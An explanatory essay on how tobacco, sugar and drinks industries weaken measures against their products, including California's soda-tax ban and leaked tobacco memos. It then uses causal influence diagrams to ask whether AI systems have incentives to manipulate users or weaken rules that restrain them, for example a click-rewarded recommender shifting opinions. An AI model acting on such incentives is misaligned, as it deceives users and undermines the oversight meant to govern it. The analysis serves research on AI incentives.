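# How industries weaken the measures against harmful products, and what this suggests about AI

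## Harmful products, the measures against them and the question

Tobacco, alcohol, sugary drinks and gambling are legal in much of the world and cause a lot of illness, debt and early death. A countermeasure is anything a society uses to limit the harm from such a product, including research, warnings, taxes, advertising limits, bans and lawsuits. Companies that sell these products have often worked to weaken the countermeasures. Researchers on the commercial determinants of health (how companies' products and conduct affect people's health) have spent years documenting how companies do this. Their findings raise the broader question of whether anything built to profit from human drives, including AI systems, ends up working against the institutions that restrain it.

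### A soda tax and the law that followed

In November 2014 voters in Berkeley, California, approved a tax of one cent per fluid ounce on distributors of sugar-sweetened drinks, the first substantial tax of its kind in the United States. *Changes in prices, sales, consumer spending, and beverage consumption one year after a tax* (Silver, Ng and colleagues, 2017) compared store checkout records from before and after the tax. In the first year, sales of taxed drinks in Berkeley were 9.6% lower than the study's model predicted they would have been without the tax, while sales at comparison stores in other Bay Area cities were 6.9% higher than predicted.

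Those numbers are less certain than they look. Only three of Berkeley's nine large groceries supplied data. Residents already got about a third as many calories from sugary drinks as the average American, and the drop in consumption in the team's telephone survey was not statistically significant. Other studies have found mixed results. *Effectiveness of implemented global dietary interventions*, a 2024 review, cites a survey in which consumption fell 21% in Berkeley while rising 4% in Oakland and San Francisco. But *Impact of soda tax on beverage price, sale, purchase, and consumption in the US*, a 2023 meta-analysis, lists a study in which households in Alameda County, which contains Berkeley, increased their consumption relative to other US households. Sales in Berkeley probably fell, but it is unclear by how much.

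San Francisco, Oakland and Albany soon passed similar taxes, and other cities began to consider them. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Cultiva La Salud v. State of California* (2023), the beverage industry then proposed a statewide ballot initiative that would have required two-thirds of voters, instead of a simple majority, to approve almost any new local tax. The industry put more than $7 million into the signature-gathering campaign, according to a newspaper report that Garibay, Burke and colleagues (2023) cite in *Examining the Role and Strategies of Advocacy Coalitions*. The initiative threatened even cities with no interest in a soda tax, and their mayors called the governor. The sponsors agreed to withdraw it after the legislature and the governor agreed to ban new soda taxes. The governor called the initiative "an abomination" and signed the ban in June 2018.

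The *Keep Groceries Affordable Act of 2018* forbids new local taxes on groceries, including soft drinks, until 1 January 2031, but leaves the four older soda taxes in place. California's constitution gives cities with their own charters some freedom to ignore state law on local matters, so the drafters added a penalty. A city found to have a constitutional right to its soda tax would lose all its revenue from sales and use taxes. In Stockton, where that revenue made up about 35% of the general fund, a nonprofit gave up on a soda tax after collecting over 6,000 signatures for it. Santa Cruz took its own measure off the ballot. Its council reconsidered the idea in 2021 and judged the penalty probably unconstitutional, but decided that the city could not afford to risk losing the revenue.

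The appeal court struck down the penalty in 2023 because it punished cities only for using a power they lawfully had. The next year, Santa Cruz voters passed the state's first soda tax since the deal (Fortune, 2025). Trade associations sued, and a judge sided with the city in June 2026. Santa Cruz Local expects an appeal. In the November 2026 midterms, Berkeley's voters voted to double their tax (Dembosky, 2026), although the Act's wording forbids increases as well as new taxes.

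So the ban may not last, but for six years no California city passed a new soda tax. It is hard to say how many would have passed one without the ban. Xavier Morales, a supporter of the tax, writes in *Berkeley's soda tax success story deserves wider attention across California* (CalMatters, 2026) that the industry had beaten soda tax campaigns in at least 31 American cities before Berkeley. The court's record ties a city's retreat directly to the penalty in only two cases, Stockton and Santa Cruz.

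### Products built around human drives

People liked sweetness, companionship, relief from tension and the chance of a win long before companies designed products around them. A cigarette delivers nicotine quickly and in small amounts, so a dependent smoker soon wants another. Drinks makers adjust sweetness until people finish the bottle, then make it available almost everywhere. Alcohol advertisers associate drinking with friendship and celebration. A slot machine shows the result within seconds of the bet and pays out unpredictably, which gives the player a reason to bet again. A company can arrive at such designs without wishing its customers ill, as long as it earns more when people come back more often and notices which designs bring them back.

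This is also why countermeasures hurt these companies in a way that safety rules don't hurt toaster makers. A toaster that cannot catch fire costs more to build, but people still buy toasters, whereas a tobacco tax that works reduces cigarette sales. Ulucanlar, Lauber and colleagues (2023), in *Corporate Political Activity*, point out that the policies the World Health Organization rates as most cost-effective against chronic disease, such as taxes and limits on advertising and availability, all aim to reduce sales or consumption. The conflict is sharper for some companies than for others. Sales of untaxed drinks in the Berkeley stores rose by 3.5%, water most of all, and beverage companies can sell water, while cigarette companies have had fewer other products to turn to.

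### Where each countermeasure is weak

Companies can respond to a countermeasure by changing a product's recipe or price, or through politics. Mialon (2020), in *An overview of the commercial determinants of health*, calls these market practices and political practices, and reports growing evidence that food, alcohol and gambling companies use political practices similar to those of the tobacco industry. The table lists the main countermeasures and where political effort can weaken each one most.

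| Countermeasure | How it limits harm | Where a company can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Establishes what the product does and which policies work | The evidence itself, through funding, selection and criticism |
| Warnings and labels | Tell buyers of a risk at the moment of purchase | The drafting of the wording; the courts |
| Taxes | Raise the price, so that people buy less | Public opinion before a vote; the level of government |
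| Advertising limits | Reduce the prompts to buy, above all for children | The drafting, with a voluntary code in place of a law; the courts |
| Bans and limits on sale | Take the product out of certain places, hours or hands | The level of government; enforcement |
| Lawsuits | Make companies pay for harm and hand over documents | Statutes that shield an industry from claims |

Nearly every other measure depends on evidence that the product is harmful. A legislator who doubts that a product causes disease has little reason to tax it. Manufactured doubt is a deliberate effort by an interested party to make a scientific finding look less settled than it is. A company can commission its own studies, publicize those that suit it and attack those that don't. Studies that an interested party funds also tend to reach conclusions that favour it, which researchers call the funding effect. This can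 happen without fraud, for instance through the choice of what to study.

Industries also try to sway public opinion, because voters decide some measures directly and politicians watch public opinion on the others. Before the Santa Cruz vote, the campaign against the tax mailed fliers, sent people door to door and advertised heavily on television and social media, Santa Cruz Local reports. The tax passed with a little over 52% of the vote. Companies often prefer to have someone else make their case. One way is through a front group, an organization that appears independent but that an industry created or pays to argue for it. A group's name alone doesn't show whether it is a front group; it is one if an industry funds and controls it without the public knowing.

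While a law is being written, company representatives offer officials their expertise, propose wording, respond to consultations and give to campaigns. Garibay and colleagues counted 11 bills for a statewide soda tax in California between 2001 and 2018. All failed, and eight never got out of committee, although on average 33 organizations supported a bill and 24 opposed it. Money may explain part of the result, since the soft drink industry spent $11.8 million on campaigns and lobbying in the state in 2017–2018, but bills fail for many reasons and most new taxes meet some opposition. Few rules govern contact between companies and officials. In the United Kingdom a treaty restricts the tobacco industry's role in health policy, but the Alcohol Health Alliance (2025), a campaign group, says little comparable exists for other industries.

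The California deal instead changed which level of government could make the rules. Through preemption, a higher level of government forbids or overrides rules made by a lower one. An industry that faces hundreds of city councils has reason to prefer a single legislature, particularly one where it has influence. But preemption can also protect health. *Legal Preemption and the Prevention of Chronic Conditions* gives the example of 1990, when Congress banned smoking on nearly all domestic flights and replaced varying state restrictions. The paper also notes that federal statutes block some state lawsuits over medical devices and over cars without airbags, so preemption can weaken litigation as well as local rules. A milder form, called floor preemption, overrides weaker local rules but lets stricter ones stand.

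Companies can challenge a law in court after it passes. In 2025, Texas passed a law requiring a warning on any food that contained one of 44 listed ingredients, and several trade associations sued. In February 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked the state from enforcing it against the associations and their members, finding that the label probably violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak, according to Mondaq's *Federal District Court Blocks Texas AG Ken Paxton From Enforcing Conspicuous Warning Label Requirement*. The judge may have been right. Courts exist partly to stop bad laws, and a court freed California's cities from the soda-tax penalty.

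Enforcement gets the least attention because it happens after newspapers have stopped covering the measure. Ulucanlar and colleagues list tactics such as steering a new policy to a hostile or apathetic agency, diverting the money that a law set aside for it, and offsetting a measure with discounts. A measure can also fall short without industry interference. Silver and colleagues found that large supermarkets in Berkeley passed the full drinks tax on to shoppers, while prices of taxed drinks fell in independent corner stores and gas stations.

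### Lobbying and deception

All of this comes under corporate political activity, which is what companies do to prevent, shape, get round or undermine public policy, or to win favourable treatment. This definition follows Ulucanlar and colleagues, who conclude that the political activity of these industries corrupts democracy. Management scholars use the term more neutrally. *The Role of Corporate Political Activity in Shaping Organizational Outcomes*, a 2026 review, treats lobbying, donations and testimony at hearings as part of a firm's strategy, with benefits and risks to the firm. Under either definition the term covers both honest and dishonest conduct, so a count of instances of corporate political activity is not a count of lies.

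It matters whether an industry opposes a measure openly or deceives people, and legality does not quite capture this difference. The business groups that sued Santa Cruz did so under their own names and published their reasons, including that the city was regulating health under the guise of a tax (CalChamber, *Santa Cruz Sweetened Beverages Tax*). Readers may think the argument weak, but they aren't misled about who is making it. A company that tells the public its product is safe while its own scientists report the opposite is deceiving people, whether or not a prosecutor could prove an offence, while a bribe is illegal even when no one lies.

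Some cases fall in between. Garibay and colleagues quote a group called Californians for Food and Beverage Choice, which argued that obesity and diabetes have many causes and that it was unfair to make sugary drinks the main culprit. These diseases do have many causes, but we can't tell from the statement alone whether it was an honest view or a way of changing the subject. That depends on what the people behind it knew and intended. Garibay and colleagues also describe a press report of a 2018 dinner between the governor and beverage representatives. Both sides said the dinner had nothing to do with the soda-tax ban, both declined to say what they had discussed, and no record of the conversation exists.

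A company can do a lot to weaken the measures against its products without lying. The California initiative was a lawful public threat, and it worked because it was credible. Stricter rules on truthfulness would not have stopped it.

### The question in two parts

An optimizer is a process that selects actions by how well they score on some measure. A profit-seeking firm is roughly an optimizer, because its managers keep what raises earnings and drop what does not, and firms that fail to do so lose out to competitors. A trained AI system is another, because training makes actions that scored well more likely. An optimizer need not be conscious or malicious. Whether it can influence politics depends on the actions available to it. A drinks company can lobby a legislature because it employs lobbyists, while a program that can only adjust the sugar in a recipe cannot, however hard it optimizes.

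Do firms that profit from human drives regularly act against what restrains them? And would an AI system trained on a similar target, such as people's approval or the time they spend with it, do so too? Answering one question does not automatically answer the other. The first covers AI companies, which also sell products and face regulators, while the second covers the systems they train.

The word "regularly" makes the question about firms hard to answer, because public-health researchers mostly study the fights that somebody noticed, and a company that quietly accepted a rule leaves little to write about. Legislative records help because they show what passed, what failed and who spent money, but they don't show what would have happened otherwise. Case studies give the order of events in a single fight. Reviews across industries can show that the same practices recur, but any bias in the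 choice of cases carries over into their findings. To learn what companies knew and intended, researchers need internal documents, which courts have obtained in quantity mainly from tobacco companies. Comparisons of industry-funded with independent studies can reveal a funding effect over hundreds of papers, but they don't explain how any one paper reached its result. Models and laboratory experiments on doubt test whether the tactics would work on scientists and the public, not whether companies use them.

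Almost none of that bears directly on AI systems. Theory does to some extent, because an argument about when weakening a rule is advantageous can apply to any optimizer that meets its conditions, but whether a given system meets them still has to be checked. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers reward AI systems for human approval and observe what they learn to do. Those experiments are recent and small, and the systems in them have had no opportunity to lobby lawmakers. Applying either these experiments or a century of tobacco politics to an AI agent at work in the world requires an argument about what firms and agents have in common.

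## Theory: when weakening a rule pays

A rule can lower a firm's profit or a trained agent's score, and weakening the rule would then raise it. Economists worked out when this pays for firms long before anyone asked the same question about software. Computer scientists later found a way to state the problem for any decision-maker.

### A campaign that pays for itself

Suppose a legislature is considering a tax that would cost a drinks company $10 million a year for 12 years, or $120 million in all. The tax has a 60% chance of passing. For $7 million, the company can run a campaign that cuts the chance to 30%. The numbers are made up, although $7 million is close to what the beverage industry reportedly put into its California initiative. Without the campaign, the company expects to lose 60% of $120 million, or $72 million. With it, the expected loss falls to $36 million. The campaign therefore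 saves the company an expected $36 million, or $29 million after subtracting what the campaign costs.

A campaign pays when the drop in the rule's chance of passing, multiplied by what the rule would cost the company, exceeds the cost of the campaign. Here a drop of six percentage points would be enough. The campaign still pays when future losses count for less than present ones. If the company discounts future money at 10% a year, the tax costs it about $68 million in today's terms and the campaign saves about $20 million.

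Now suppose the tax would be worth $20 a year to each of a million residents, through better health and lower medical costs. Over 12 years they would gain $240 million, twice what the company would lose. The company's campaign reduces each resident's expected benefit by $72. If a resident gave $72 to a campaign for the tax, the gift would equal about one hundred-thousandth of the company's spending. Assuming money works equally well for both sides, the resident could expect to get back less than a tenth of a cent. No single resident therefore has a financial reason to contribute, even though a campaign that cancelled out the company's would be worth $72 million to the residents together.

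The economist Mancur Olson (1965) generalized this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action*. People in a large group who share an interest often don't find it worthwhile, as individuals, to help organize for it. Olson (2008) explains in his encyclopedia entry "Collective action" that each member of a large group benefits whether or not they help, and no member can secure the benefit alone. Small groups can use selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes.

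Companies have the same problem among themselves. If the $10 million annual loss is split equally among ten firms, the campaign saves each of them $3.6 million. None would pay $7 million alone, but all would gain by paying $700,000 each. Yet a firm that drops out saves $700,000 and loses only $360,000 if the campaign becomes a tenth less effective. A trade association can keep firms contributing by offering services only to members who pay dues. The problem also shrinks when one firm is much bigger than the rest. A firm with half the market would save $18 million, so it would pay for the whole campaign itself. Its rivals would then benefit for free, which Olson called the "exploitation of the great by the small".

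Still, the public sometimes organizes. In California, more organizations supported the average soda-tax bill than opposed it. A medical society already has staff and paying members, and a foundation can spend money without expecting a return. But these groups have to find people willing to pay for a benefit that mostly goes to others, whereas the drinks company only has to weigh its own costs and gains.

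### Regulation as something an industry buys

Olson's argument became part of a theory of regulation in 1971, with George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler, a Chicago economist, claimed that industries usually acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He had in mind subsidies, limits on new competitors, restrictions on substitute products and price-fixing. A political party needs votes and resources, and an industry can offer both. Voters have little reason to study bills that barely affect them. A representative who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten committed enemies, and the voters who mildly disliked those favours may not provide enough support for re-election.

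Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks and had less to fear on long hauls. States with longer average rail hauls did allow heavier trucks, as did states with more trucks on farms and better roads. Together these factors accounted for about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern fits railroad influence, but the link with better roads also fits a government trying to protect its highways. His second test, on when states began to license 11 occupations, gave results he called "not robust".

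A later essay in ProMarket says Stigler "overclaims", and his fellow economist Sam Peltzman has offered a less absolute version of the theory, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). The original version doesn't fit the measures against harmful products well. Stigler conceded that some regulation clearly burdens an industry, such as the heavy tax on whiskey, but he thought such cases exceptional. They make up much of the regulation of tobacco and alcohol, so his account of why industries have a political advantage is more useful here than his claim that they usually win.

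### Drawing the incentive

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general account, developed to analyse AI systems. It represents a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, in which an arrow from one item to another means that the first directly affects the second. The drinks company's diagram contains a decision D (whether to campaign), a rule R (whether the tax passes) and a utility U (profit). The campaign affects the tax and the tax affects profit, so a path runs D → R → U. Another arrow runs from D to U because the campaign costs money.

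An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its influence over that variable matters to its payoff. The test for a company starts with its best decision and keeps all of that decision's effects except the one on the rule. The rule instead gets the chance of passing it would have had under some other decision. If this changes expected profit under every optimal policy, the company has an instrumental control incentive on the rule. In symbols, the condition is E[U(R′)] ≠ E[U], where E is the expected value, U is the company's profit, and R′ is the rule as it would have been under the other decision.

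In the example, the company's best decision is to campaign, with an expected loss of $43 million ($7 million for the campaign plus $36 million in expected tax). If the company paid for the campaign but the tax kept its 60% chance, the expected loss would be $79 million. The incentive exists because these two figures differ.

The company would also have an incentive to control the tax if the campaign cost $40 million. The definition is satisfied because the company would lose only $36 million, instead of an expected $72 million, if it could have the campaign's effect on the tax without paying. But since it would have to pay, it would do better to stay out of politics and accept the larger expected loss. A company can thus have an incentive to control a rule and still be right to leave it alone. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams cannot show how strong one incentive is compared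 with another.

The diagrams can rule incentives out. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on R if and only if some path of arrows leads from D through R to U. If no such path exists, no choice of numbers can create the incentive, whereas a path guarantees only that some choices will. The requirement that the path begin at the decision corrects an earlier definition, which covered things an agent could not bring about. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that under the earlier definition, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

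### A company and its recommender

A recommender algorithm, the program that chooses which posts a social media user sees, has far fewer ways to influence a rule than a whole company, which can, for example, fund research or file lawsuits.

Everitt and colleagues use such a program as their main safety example. Its designers reward it for clicks. The posts it shows can change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on next, so the program has an incentive to influence those opinions. For instance, it might show posts that stir up strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the program instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Changing the user's opinions then does not increase the program's reward. This works only if the separate model accurately predicts what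 the user would have clicked on if earlier posts had not influenced them.

Now suppose a law limits recommendations to children and so reduces clicks. The company that owns the program can lobby against the law. If the program's posts have no effect on legislation, the program cannot affect the law and therefore has no incentive to weaken it. On a very large site, though, posts could change voters' opinions of the law, and voters could change the law, so the program could in principle weaken it. A program that learns from clicks in the minutes after each post would still be unlikely to learn to do this, because the extra clicks from repeal would arrive years later, mixed with the effects of everything else that had happened since.

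The program could also weaken the law as a side effect, which Everitt and colleagues exclude from their definition of an incentive. If angry posts about the law happen to attract clicks, the program will show more of them, and the law may lose support, even if its repeal would not change the program's score.

An optimizer will tend to act to weaken a rule when the rule lowers its score, its available actions can change the rule, and the process that selects its actions rewards the ones that do. Those actions have to produce a net gain, and that gain has to reach the selection process. Executives can estimate the savings from a campaign before they pay for it, and they can copy what worked for another industry. A simple recommender learns only from rewards it has already received. An AI system that can plan is more like the executives, since it could work out the gain in advance, provided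 it is in fact pursuing the score.

An incentive describes what a decision-maker would do if it pursued its goals optimally, but real decision-makers often fall short of that. Carey and colleagues write that incentives predict behaviour "(imperfectly)", assuming the agent is "smart enough" to do what serves its goals. A company may overlook a cheap campaign, or its managers may have scruples about running it. Training an AI system may stop at a policy that scores well but isn't optimal. We therefore have to observe a given firm or system to learn whether it acts on its incentive.

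### Why companies spend so little

If $7 million can save $36 million, companies should keep spending more on politics until an extra dollar returns no more than a dollar. The economist Gordon Tullock asked in 1972 why they don't, and *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) revisits his question with newer data. Candidates and parties raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, in a year when the federal government spent $2 trillion. Defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million, while the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement.

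If one economist's estimates are right, $192,000 in political contributions in 1985 bought sugar producers more than $5 billion over five years. Returns that large should attract every company, so it is puzzling that 40% of the Fortune 500 did not have a political action committee, the body through which a company's managers can pool donations to candidates. Only 4% of these committees' contributions to congressional candidates came near the legal limit of $10,000.

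Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that campaign contributions buy very little. They surveyed nearly 40 studies of whether donations change votes in Congress, and in three out of four instances the donations had no statistically significant effect or appeared to reduce support. They also analysed House votes from 1978 to 1994 on bills that mattered to the US Chamber of Commerce. Once they allowed for each legislator's usual voting pattern, changes in donations made no detectable difference. Most of the money came from individuals, who gave about $115 on average. Ansolabehere and colleagues think these people give for much the same reasons they give to charity.

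These findings challenge the worked example's most generous assumption, that $7 million buys a drop of 30 percentage points. If it bought only half a point, the company would be spending $7 million to save $600,000, and no sensible company would do that. The low sums are a good reason to doubt that most political spending is nearly as effective as in the example.

These findings are weaker evidence that companies leave rules alone. Interest groups spent about $3 billion on lobbying in 1997–1998, ten times what their committees gave to candidates. Ansolabehere and colleagues found surprisingly little evidence, however, on whether lobbying changes policy. Studies of votes in Congress also leave out bills that die in committee, as most of California's soda-tax bills did, and deals like the one that ended the California initiative before it reached a ballot. By Olson's own argument, an industry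 will spend less than its members' combined interest would justify, because each firm hopes that the others will pay.

### Firms that ask for rules

Rules do not always hurt firms, although the theory so far assumes they do. The economist Bruce Yandle discovered this in 1976, when he joined a federal council and began reviewing proposed regulations. He expected businesses to welcome his efforts to get rid of costly rules, but some of their representatives were afraid he would succeed.

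Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why businesses may support a rule that moral campaigners also want. Its example is laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they shut down the legal competition. His later essay, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), adds that the bootleggers' support depends on the details of the law. They would not back a ban on Sunday drinking, since they need people to drink. His best example is a 1977 American clean-air law that made every new coal-fired power plant install costly scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Environmental groups mostly celebrated, and so did producers of dirty coal, because the law removed much of the advantage of cleaner coal.

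Even a rule that improves health or safety can help large firms compete against small ones. Conversable Economist cites drug approval, which established companies can afford more easily than small innovators, and the American banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the market.

Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, is a harder case because the rule concerned a product that kills its users. The company fought the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate tobacco up to the Supreme Court, but in February 2000 it began to seek regulation by the same agency. President Obama signed the resulting law in June 2009 and presented it as a victory over the tobacco industry. The Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’* (2009) pointed out that Philip Morris had championed the bill for years.

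Critics suspected that limits on advertising and new products would protect the market leader. Suppose, for example, that a company sells 50 of every 100 packs of cigarettes, and a new law restricts advertising. Total sales fall to 96 packs, but rivals can no longer use advertising to enter the market, so the company's share rises to 53%. It now sells about 51 packs, which leaves it slightly better off even though the law has reduced smoking.

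The path D → R → U still exists in such a case, and the company still has an incentive to control the rule, but it now gains by strengthening it. The company's incentive also depends on what it expects to happen otherwise. The drinks company facing an expected loss of $72 million would support a milder law that was certain to cost it $30 million, if that law ruled out the tax.

This flexibility is a danger, because no behaviour could count against the theory if both opposing and supporting a rule count as self-interest. The theory can be tested only if someone works out beforehand who gains from each provision. A self-interested market leader should then back the provisions that burden its rivals and resist those that shrink the whole market. The same test applies to AI companies that call for regulation. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) expects large technology companies to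 shape the rules that are supposed to constrain them.

The public evidence doesn't settle why Philip Morris supported FDA regulation. The company said it wanted national manufacturing standards and fairer competition against counterfeit and smuggled cigarettes, according to Convenience Store News' *Philip Morris Affirms Support of FDA Measures*. *Thank You for Regulating*, a law review article written before the Act passed, reports that some public-health advocates believed the company had changed its mind for legitimate reasons, while others saw only self-interest. To decide between these views, we would need to know how the company's executives expected the law to affect its sales.

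## What internal company documents show

The best evidence of what managers believed about their own product is what they wrote to each other. Companies rarely publish these documents, so researchers get them from lawsuits, leaks and the letters kept by scientists who advised an industry. Researchers have millions of documents on tobacco, a few hundred on sugar and, since November 2025, a growing number on social media.

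### The plan of December 1953

The first solid evidence that smoking is harmful appeared in 1950, according to *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, a paper on attacks on public-health science. Late in 1953 another team reported that painting cigarette tar on mice caused tumours. The press covered the result widely, and tobacco shares fell.

In mid-December the heads of the leading American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and turned to Hill and Knowlton, a public relations firm. Its head, John Hill, thought flat denial would fail and advised the companies to call for more research and pay for it themselves. His planners wanted "research" in the new organization's name to make its statements more credible.

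The companies announced the plan on 4 January 1954 in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers that scientists disagreed about the causes of lung cancer and that nobody had proved that smoking was one of them. They called people's health a responsibility that came before every other business consideration. They also promised to fund research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, led by a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" and advised by a board of outside scientists.

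Six manufacturers founded the committee, according to *Blowing Smoke*, an exhibition on the history of smoking and health by the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society. Olson thought small groups like this could organize easily. But any one company could still have gained by advertising its own brand as safer, and each such claim would have reminded smokers that cigarettes might be dangerous. A joint committee let the companies give the same answer about safety instead.

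In *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, Brandt (2012), a historian of medicine at Harvard, argues that the tobacco industry set out to create a scientific controversy and needed academics with financial ties to it to do so. He thinks other industries later copied the approach. The case against the companies rests on what they did with the research they paid for in the two decades after the Frank Statement of January 1954, and on what they wrote to each other during that time. The Frank Statement alone would not prove Brandt right, because a company that sincerely doubted the early studies might also have paid for more research, and a few respectable scientists did have doubts at the time.

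### How honest studies kept the question open

Much of the research was real. The committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, gave grants to scientists at good universities, and many of them studied the basic biology of cancer, including heredity and viruses. Their findings could be sound and still be useful to a cigarette company.

An industry can use research to argue for delay without faking any of it. Suppose a geneticist with an industry grant finds that lung cancer runs in some families. This doesn't weaken the evidence against cigarettes, since a person can inherit a risk and add to it by smoking. But a company spokesman can truthfully say that lung cancer has several causes and that scientists are still investigating them. The study also raises new questions, as most studies do, and the industry can offer to fund research on them. This spending looks like good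 faith, and as long as the research continues, the spokesman can ask legislators to wait for the results.

The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society blames governments, universities, foundations and health organizations as well as the manufacturers, accusing them of becoming addicted to money for "endless research, not action". That is a campaigner's judgement, and some of the research was surely worth doing. But it explains why a scientist could accept a grant in good conscience and still help the companies delay a warning label.

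Lawyers also helped choose the research projects, a role the Frank Statement had not mentioned. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) traces their involvement through documents from Brown and Williamson, an American cigarette maker, and its parent, British American Tobacco. A lawyer defending the company against sick smokers has to consider whether a project's results might help or hurt in court, whereas a scientific board would normally consider whether the project was likely to teach anyone something important.

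The most famous document is a 1969 proposal from Brown and Williamson. Its writer suggested adding editorial text to cigarette advertisements to counter "the anti-cigarette forces", and wrote that "Doubt is our product". The doubt was meant to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind that linked smoking to disease. *Smoking and Health Proposal*, a page on the industry-influence wiki SourceWatch, offers only an educated guess about who wrote the document.

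The memo was a proposal for advertising, although people often quote it as if it were the industry's research plan. Its writer also claimed that a controversy would give the company an opportunity to present "the real facts about smoking and health", so a generous reader could conclude that the writer believed in the product. Fred Panzer's 1972 memo is harder to read that way. Panzer was vice president of public relations at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body. According to SourceWatch's *Roper Proposal*, he described a "holding strategy" that the industry had followed for nearly 20 years in litigation, politics and public opinion. It involved creating doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it", though someone who believed the charge was false would have had good reason to deny it.

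Senior management also knew that smoking was dangerous. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown and Williamson's general counsel, wrote a memo about how the Surgeon General's coming report on smoking might hurt the business. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats it as evidence that top executives knew this by the early 1960s. Yeaman wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. For decades afterwards the industry told the public that nicotine was not addictive.

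These documents are better evidence of what the companies intended than of whether they succeeded. Panzer called the strategy brilliant, but he worked in public relations and was judging a public relations campaign. The campaign did not stop the scientists on the Surgeon General's committee from concluding in January 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. If it gained the companies time, it probably did so mainly by influencing smokers, juries and legislators, which fits the 1969 memo's focus on the general public. Estimating how many years it gained them requires other kinds of evidence.

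The documents cover more than research. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a paper on the lessons of tobacco control, describes a 1989 planning document written for a large UK-based tobacco company. The document shows that companies knew their voluntary agreements on labels and marketing did not work. They promoted these agreements anyway, to prevent binding rules and keep their access to governments. The paper also cites documents showing that the real purpose of the industry's programmes against youth smoking was to fight regulation. An outsider who saw only the programmes could easily have mistaken them for a concession.

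### From a leak to a racketeering verdict

The Brown and Williamson papers became public after Merrell Williams, who worked for one of the company's law firms, stole copies of confidential files. Two lawyers opposing the industry passed them to Congress, and someone calling himself "Mr. Butts" sent a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor and anti-tobacco activist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Glantz and his colleagues used the papers for a series of articles in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. The introduction to the series, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), lists the material's origins as an anonymous source, Congress and a former British American Tobacco officer's private papers.

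Lawsuits then made many more documents public. American states sued the companies over the cost of treating sick smokers, and the courts made the companies hand over their files. Most of the states settled in 1998. The settlement dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and a third body that studied indoor air, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, a study of tobacco companies at scientific conferences. The UCSF Industry Documents Library now lists 14 million tobacco documents that anyone can search.

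The US government brought its own case against the major cigarette companies in 1999, under a racketeering law written for organized crime. In 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had spent decades deceiving the public about the harm and addictiveness of smoking. She concluded that they had formed a continuing illegal "enterprise", the law's term for a group acting together for a common purpose. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* notes that she also thought their conduct was likely to continue. Her order barred the companies from rebuilding the dissolved research bodies in another form. An appeals court upheld most of the decision in 2009.

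This verdict deserves more weight than a historian's reading of the same papers, because the companies had their own lawyers and experts in court and could produce other documents in their defense. But the verdict isn't independent of the historians, since Brandt testified for the government as a paid expert, as the US Department of Justice's *United States’ Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt* records. Even so, few claims about corporate deception have held up under such a hard test.

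### Project 226

No court has held a trial of that kind over sugar. The best-known evidence comes from a much smaller set of papers that Cristin Kearns, a dentist turned UCSF researcher, found in archives.

The Sugar Research Foundation was the American sugar industry's research body. In 1964 its vice president, John Hickson, proposed a "major program" against negative attitudes to sugar, partly through research that would "refute our detractors". According to Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research*, Hickson then recruited Fredrick Stare, chair of Harvard's nutrition department, to the foundation's scientific advisory board. In July 1965, just after articles in a medical journal linked table sugar to coronary heart disease, he approached Mark Hegsted, a nutrition scientist in Stare's department. Hegsted and his colleague Robert McGandy agreed to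 review the evidence for a fee.

The foundation called the review Project 226. The foundation paid about $50,000 for it in 2016 dollars, according to UCSF's *Sugar papers reveal industry role shifting national heart disease focus* (2016). *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, 2016) found that the foundation also set the review's aim, supplied articles for it and received drafts. The review appeared in two parts in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967 and did not disclose the foundation's funding or role.

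McGandy, Hegsted and Stare concluded that there was "no doubt" that cutting fat was the best dietary way to prevent coronary heart disease. Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz think McGandy and his colleagues reached this conclusion by applying a double standard, closely criticizing the studies against sugar but giving "few study characteristics and no quantitative results" for the studies they cited in favour of cutting fat (quoted in MPR News, *50 years ago, sugar industry quietly paid scientists to point blame*, 2016).

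The Sugar Association, which grew out of the foundation, replied that the foundation should have been more transparent, and that journals in 1967 did not expect authors to disclose funding as they do today. That is a fair defence of not disclosing the funding, but it doesn't address the sponsor's part in setting the aim and seeing drafts. Today's readers would want to know about that even if the authors had disclosed the funding.

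### Did the money change the review?

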